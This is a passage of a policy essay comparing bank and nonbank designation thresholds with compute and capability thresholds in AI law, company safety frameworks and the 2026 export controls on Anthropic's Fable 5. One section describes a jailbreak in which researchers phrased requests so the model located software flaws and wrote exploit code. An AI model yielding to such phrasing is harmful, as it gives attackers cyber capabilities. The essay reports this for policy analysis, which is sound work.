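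Fernando Restoy, then chair of the Bank's Financial Stability Institute, made a related point in 2021 about the slogan "same activity, same regulation". Many companies lend money, and some hold customers' cash. The danger in banking comes from doing both together, because a bank funds long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Separate rules for lending and holding cash, applied to every company, would not address this danger, which is the main reason for regulating banks as banks.

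This test gives sensible results for most of the earlier cases. GE Capital made loans lasting years with money it had to repay within months, so it made sense to regulate the firm. Hundreds of separate money market funds had the same weakness, so it made sense to regulate the product. MetLife is a harder case because its policy guarantees and short-term borrowing depended on the same balance sheet, which favors supervising the firm, but many other insurers sold similar funding agreements, which favors regulating the product.

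A defender of the 2026 proposal could accept nearly all of this, because the Council would keep its power to designate. The remaining dispute is about how much harm waiting could do. Asking the regulators first does little harm when a risky practice is growing slowly, and it may solve the problem. But if a firm depends on lenders who can withdraw their money overnight, the Council has to act well before the trouble is obvious, and the required steps could take too long. The Council could reduce this danger by reviewing the firm while it talks to the regulators, but under the proposal it would generally have to talk to them first.

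### Twelve years without a new designation

The Council designated MetLife in December 2014 and has designated no nonbank since. According to the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for a meeting every quarter. Officials explained that no company had come up for designation and that two other committees, which met regularly, were watching for risks.

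The inspectors general, who audit most of the Council's member agencies, accepted this explanation. They found no problem with the Council's efforts to meet its duties under section 113, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only while a company is under in-depth review. They had also planned to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, but decided not to because the Council was about to change it.

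The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The committee is also meant to help the Council consider firms for designation, and under the 2023 guidance senior officials can ask it for an initial analysis of a company before any formal review. The officials evidently never asked for one during the period the auditors covered. Only the last eight months of that period came after the Council adopted the 2023 guidance, so the audit provides little evidence of how that version works.

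The MetLife ruling and the Treasury Secretary's veto probably explain the long gap in designations at least as much as the wording of the guidance does. The Council named no new firms between 2015 and 2019, when the 2012 guidance was still in force. It also named none in the 14 months between adopting the 2023 guidance and the change of administration in January 2025, although Yellen's Council had just removed what it regarded as unwarranted hurdles. Fourteen months is a short time, however, given that the final stage of MetLife's review alone took 17. These dates give little support to critics who might blame the guidance for the gap, or to supporters of activity rules who might take the gap as proof that designation is unnecessary.

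A lack of designations could also reflect success, failure or luck. Firms may have stayed safer because they feared designation, or the Council may have missed a dangerous firm that has not yet run into trouble. March 2020 might have been the best test, but the Federal Reserve rescued the markets, so nobody knows which nonbanks would otherwise have failed.

Even a long calm period is weak evidence when disasters are rare. Suppose that under one policy a nonbank failure causes a crisis once every 25 years on average, and under a better policy once every 50. The chance of 12 years without such a crisis is about 61 percent under the worse policy and 78 percent under the better one. Someone who initially thought the two policies equally likely to be in force would put the chance of the better one at only 56 percent after 12 quiet years.

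## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Less than four years after the Council dropped its size thresholds for nonbanks, governments began to write similar thresholds, based on training compute, into rules for AI. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training a model. A rule based on the model's capabilities would be the most direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that developers often discover those capabilities only after training the model or even after releasing it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it.

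Compute had also been a good guide to ability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a language model makes fewer errors in predicting text as its training compute grows. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, 10,000 times as much. GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent, while GPT-4 could pass many professional exams. But scaling laws predict a model's average error, not when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

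### Calculating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

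| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | About 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with the EU's 10^25 threshold | Nearly four times as much | One third as much |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them for any one token. Someone who put all 671 billion into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was above the EU threshold.

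Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of the rated speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and two and a half years to reach 10^26. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without seeing the model or its data, so a regulator need not rely entirely on the developer's figures.

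### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules. According to its *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold and end only if the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument, so a provider can't gain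 time with a weak one.

This right of rebuttal makes the threshold less rigid than the one for US banks, because a provider can dispute the number's relevance to its model as well as the calculation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose", a status that brings lighter duties such as keeping technical documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which gave companies nothing simple to check. The Commission thought it infeasible to list all the relevant abilities. It chose compute because a single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of its training data, although it called compute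 an "imperfect proxy".

The guidelines allow exceptions above and below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than the threshold can be. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most businesses could afford.

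The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought Brussels time. The amendments do not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission must adjust when technology makes this necessary.

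### The federal order and California's first bill

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, report how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, because officials feared that a much smaller specialized model could help someone design a pathogen.

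The order did not last long enough for anyone to learn how well its threshold worked. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). An export-control rule from the last days of the Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold, but the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

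California's legislature had meanwhile passed Senate Bill 1047, which also used 10^26. Critics objected that falling chip prices would soon bring ordinary models above that figure, so the bill's sponsors also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers would have had to submit safety plans for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed.

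Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

The point about smaller models was a good criticism of the threshold but a weaker reason to reject the whole bill. If small models can also be dangerous, the state needs further rules for them, and leaving large models unregulated does not help. The biology threshold in Biden's order was one such rule.

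### The state laws now in place

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost condition with a revenue condition. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

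| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Publication** | A basic report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, plus summaries of the catastrophic risks assessed for each model |
| **Reports to the state** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | Regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models |
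| **Honesty** | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |

The revenue condition exempts small companies from all but the basic duties. It could also exempt a start-up that has raised $5 billion and earned almost nothing, even if that start-up trains one of the world's most powerful models. A company that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations does not have even the basic duties, even if its revenue is $100 billion.

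New York eventually adopted almost the same terms as California. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copied California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue condition nearly word for word. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

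New York also requires large frontier developers to register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, runs the system and opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies have until January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, to register. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

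| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Provider can rebut the presumption | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
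| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The main change to a threshold in 2026 was New York's switch from compute spending to revenue. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, and it takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups this law with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

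StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits and might limit the computing power AI companies use. With such a limit, the state would restrict compute itself as well as using it to identify the companies that need supervision.

Congress could override the state thresholds. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December.

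### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. The Council used its $50 billion threshold for nonbanks in a similar way between 2012 and 2019.

Compute suits this limited role because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a model's abilities come later and are harder to interpret, and the number of users becomes known only after release.

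A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone. A university group or a company that adapts an existing model will use far fewer than 10^26 operations, and can tell that it is exempt without legal advice. Developers above the threshold have spent so much on chips that a safety report adds little to their costs. Belfield makes a similar point about costs, and expected in 2024 that only a few companies would carry out the largest training runs in the coming years.

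Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below it will usually get a less capable model. Banks just below the $10 billion asset threshold gave up only a little growth to delay crossing it. An AI company aiming to build the best model would have to give up much more. The incentive to stay below is probably stronger for companies some way behind the leaders. Such a company might plan a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and settle for 9.5 × 10^25.

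California's SB 53 shows why legislators keep using training compute as a threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, and few other measures do, but none of the criteria concerns how closely a measure tracks danger.

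The harm from wrongly including a harmless model depends on how severe the duties are. Under California's law, the developer would have to write some reports. If the same threshold triggered a ban or an expensive license, the mistake would do far more harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy for risk" that is suitable only for initial screening. But such screening offers no protection from models that never reach the threshold.

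### Capable models below the threshold

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. o1 did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and it improved further when it had more time to reason.

Training-compute thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to reason when it answers a user. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 7 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Letting the model reason 100 times as long may produce a much better answer, but it does not change the model's training compute, and so does not change its legal status.

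Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. DeepSeek's models provide firmer evidence because the company published more about them. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and reported that R1 did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Training DeepSeek-V3 had used a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, and the extra training for R1 took a small fraction of what V3 had used.

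DeepSeek also used R1 for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than learning the same skills from scratch. DeepSeek took a model with about 32 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 63.6 percent for o1-mini. By the standard formula, its total training compute was only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

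The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The final version has no such clause. The earlier clause would not have covered DeepSeek's distilled model anyway, because R1, the model it was distilled from, was itself trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the distillation was cheap.

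These examples show that a model can rank among the most capable of its time with far less compute than its rivals. They do not prove that the thresholds missed a serious threat, because a high score in a mathematics contest does not make a model dangerous. Capable models trained with less compute are a particular problem for the EU, where the presumption is meant to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. IndyMac, which was risky but too small for the Council's size threshold, is a fair comparison.

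Distillation only partly weakens the case for compute thresholds, because someone must usually train a strong model before anyone can copy its skills. Rules for the strong model could require its developer to watch for large-scale copying, but they can't do much to prevent copying if the developer lets anyone download the model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below even the EU's threshold.

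Heim and Koessler accept that this weakens the link between a threshold and risk, but they expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. That expectation was reasonable in 2024, but it is less safe if AI systems take over much of AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such systems could find a far more efficient design, which would very quickly make training compute a worse proxy for risk.

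Training methods applied after the main run have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these methods can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. These methods usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, so counting that compute would hardly change the total.

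### What counts as training

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, because scaling laws describe this stage and later adjustments used too little compute to matter. The second reason has become weaker. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later stages used 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many observers expected that share to grow.

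The laws, by contrast, count more than pre-training compute. California and New York include compute used for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU also includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model) (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The state laws do not mention synthetic data.

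Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data.

| Method | What it counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heim and Koessler's | Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 |
| California's and New York's, if synthetic data does not count | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| The EU's | All three | 1.05 × 10^25 |

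Only the EU's method puts this model above 10^25. A developer trying to avoid the threshold might therefore buy its synthetic data from another company or reuse data it had generated for an earlier model, and then dispute whether the compute used to generate that data counts toward the new model.

Failed runs raise a similar question about which operations count. Large training runs often crash, and developers restart them from a saved copy. If a company loses the last fifth of a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and repeats it, its chips perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations, but the finished model reflects only 9 × 10^25 of them. California's law refers to the computing power "used" to train a model, which leaves unclear whether the lost work counts. The EU's guidelines count compute that contributes directly to updating the model, which suggests that discarded work might not count.

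Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if models go on learning after release. If that learning counts as training, a model's total training compute will rise for as long as people use it, and even a modest model could eventually cross the threshold. They worry that legislators must answer such questions precisely while methods keep changing, and that different states may give different answers. California and New York have so far avoided conflicting answers by using the same definition, although their regulators could still interpret it differently.

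These details rarely matter for a leading developer, because its models exceed the thresholds whichever method is used. They matter most for companies close to a threshold, and it was also banks close to a threshold that did most of the rearranging.

### How many models the thresholds cover

A screening threshold is useful only if regulators have time to examine the models above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. Far fewer had passed 10^26. One was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimated was trained with several times that amount of compute.

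Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would pass 10^26. If the number of models above 10^25 grows steadily from Epoch AI's count to the forecast range, it will be roughly 50 to 80 at the end of 2026. Outsiders can't check this exactly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. The Commission should have a better count from the notifications it receives, and the AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

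Even at the low end of that estimate, the EU's threshold covers too many models to identify only the most advanced. GPT-4 used about twice the threshold's compute in 2023, and by late 2026 it was far behind the best models. The number of developers has grown much less than the number of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at five to ten companies in the United States, so a regulator can probably oversee them all even if most models on its list are no longer remarkable.

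A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated much faster than a fixed asset threshold for banks. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold in around 20 months. Bowman's proposal would raise the bank thresholds by 42 percent, and the US economy took about seven years to grow by that much.

It is also less clear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Growth in banking and the economy is a reason to raise asset thresholds. For AI, cheaper chips and experience with harmless models are reasons to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because each year they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler list reasons for both and do not think the right direction is obvious.

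Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Like the Basel Committee's score for banks, it would adjust automatically as the industry grew.

Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to plan, because its status would depend on the size of its competitors' training runs, which are often secret. The rule would also stop covering new models of a given size about 20 months after that size was the largest in the world. If a model of that size could help someone build a biological weapon, it could still do so after larger models appeared, and by then many more companies could afford to train one.

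## Capability thresholds for AI models

A model's capabilities are more directly tied to the danger it poses than its training compute is, but it is much harder to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold and propose a different use for each.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^25 FLOP | Choosing which models to examine |
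| Capability | What a model can do | Significant help to a novice making a biological weapon | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards |
| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | A 0.01 percent rise in the chance that an attacker obtains such a weapon | Deciding how much danger is acceptable |

Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for that, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

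A government can calculate a capability threshold from the amount of extra risk it will accept, although every number in the calculation is a guess. Suppose it will accept at most one extra successful attack per century because of a new model. It expects 20 groups to attempt an attack each year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model. The limit allows 0.01 extra successes a year, or 0.05 percentage points for each group. The capability threshold is therefore the amount of help that raises a group's chance from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from getting that help, the model could raise the other two groups' chances by ten times as much without exceeding the limit.

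Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict. Macey had made a similar complaint about the Council's treatment of MetLife.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, the company released all its models under ASL-2, whose safeguards included training them to refuse dangerous requests. The next relevant threshold was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to significantly help people with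 basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

Nobody can test this by asking novices to build a weapon, so Anthropic used substitute tests. In one trial, described in the system card (the technical report published with a model), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and writing a good plan does not show that someone could produce a working weapon. The definition also does not quantify "significantly", so someone had to judge whether scoring two and a half times as high was enough.

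Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved more modestly and remained under the ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without ever concluding that the model had crossed the capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy also requires these safeguards when it has not shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, but it kept the option of removing the protections if later tests were reassuring.

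The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to find ways around them. To make the model's weights (its learned parameters) harder to steal, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The weights are very large files, so copying them would take a long time or use a conspicuous amount of bandwidth.

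If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, the mistake did fairly little harm, because Anthropic only used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. That makes "we cannot rule it out" a sensible standard for a company deciding about its own product, but a government agency would find it harder to defend. Judge Collyer faulted the Council for repeating that firms "could suffer losses" without estimating those losses, and "we cannot rule it out" is an even weaker claim. A legislature that wanted this standard would do better to write the burden of proof into the statute, as the EU did with its compute presumption.

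### Three company frameworks and their revisions

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. The best-known frameworks use different terms for a similar idea.

| Company | Thresholds | Main dangers covered | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft |
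| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | Stronger security, and a reviewed argument that release is safe |

OpenAI's entries come from its rewritten framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from the third version of its framework, dated September 2025. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, without proof that either model had crossed the threshold.

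The companies can also change their own rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its published policy did not define ASL-4, although the company said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

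In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready, partly because its competitors had made no equivalent commitment. It promised regular public risk reports instead. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The Council has also rewritten its designation guidance repeatedly, but since 2019 it has had to invite public comment first, and MetLife was able to enforce the guidance against it in court. California's SB 53 gives the public a little of this protection. Large frontier developers must include their thresholds in the safety frameworks they publish and must justify material changes, but they still choose the thresholds.

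### Designation below the EU's compute threshold

To designate a model under the EU AI Act when its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
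- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion in Annex XIII is mainly about what a model can do. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how widely people use it. The annex is therefore more like the list of considerations in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act than a capability threshold, and it also contains a minor size threshold. This breadth gives the Commission discretion to act on a model like DeepSeek's R1, but a provider cannot easily predict the result.

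The Commission can start the designation process itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Council, by contrast, must reconsider each of its designations every year, even if the firm does not ask.

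The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how useful the power is, since the Commission could not enforce the duties that follow designation until August, and most leading models exceed the compute threshold anyway.

### A classified threshold in the United States

The US government adopted its own capability threshold in June 2026. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

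Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Secrecy makes sense here because a published cyber test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass, but companies have trouble disputing results they cannot see. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order does not define a standard for designation and that developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate".

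CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). AI developers cannot read the framework, whereas banks can look up the $250 billion threshold and nonbanks can read the Council's guidance.

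### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026, a week after the order. Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to a small group of trusted organizations. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it, effective immediately, to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

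Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter justified the restrictions by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk would matter only if the models were powerful, but the letter set no capability threshold. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals of every country, without explaining which military uses the models made possible.

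A "jailbreak" of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way of phrasing requests so that the model would identify software flaws it was supposed to leave alone. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, could write the same exploit.

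Officials described their reasons differently. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the reported weaknesses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also acknowledged that there had been no interagency review, which he said the law did not require (S&P Global, 2026).

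The way the controls ended is the best evidence that they did not depend on capability alone. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had weighed "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the same underlying abilities. A threshold based only on capability could not have allowed Fable 5 to return unchanged in ability, and it would have given no reason to let Mythos 5 return before the similarly capable but better-guarded Fable 5.

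Capability probably still helped determine which company received a letter, since other models that could reproduce the Amazon result stayed on the market. Politics may also have mattered, because the administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, raises that history but concedes that the controls may have been legitimate.

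Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). MetLife had answers to most such questions before it went to court, after a final stage of review that took 17 months, whereas Anthropic lost its product within hours. A 17-month review would be useless for a model that could help attackers immediately, so some emergency power makes sense. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

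The letter also made the order's voluntary pathway less voluntary for other developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway.

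### How far to trust the tests

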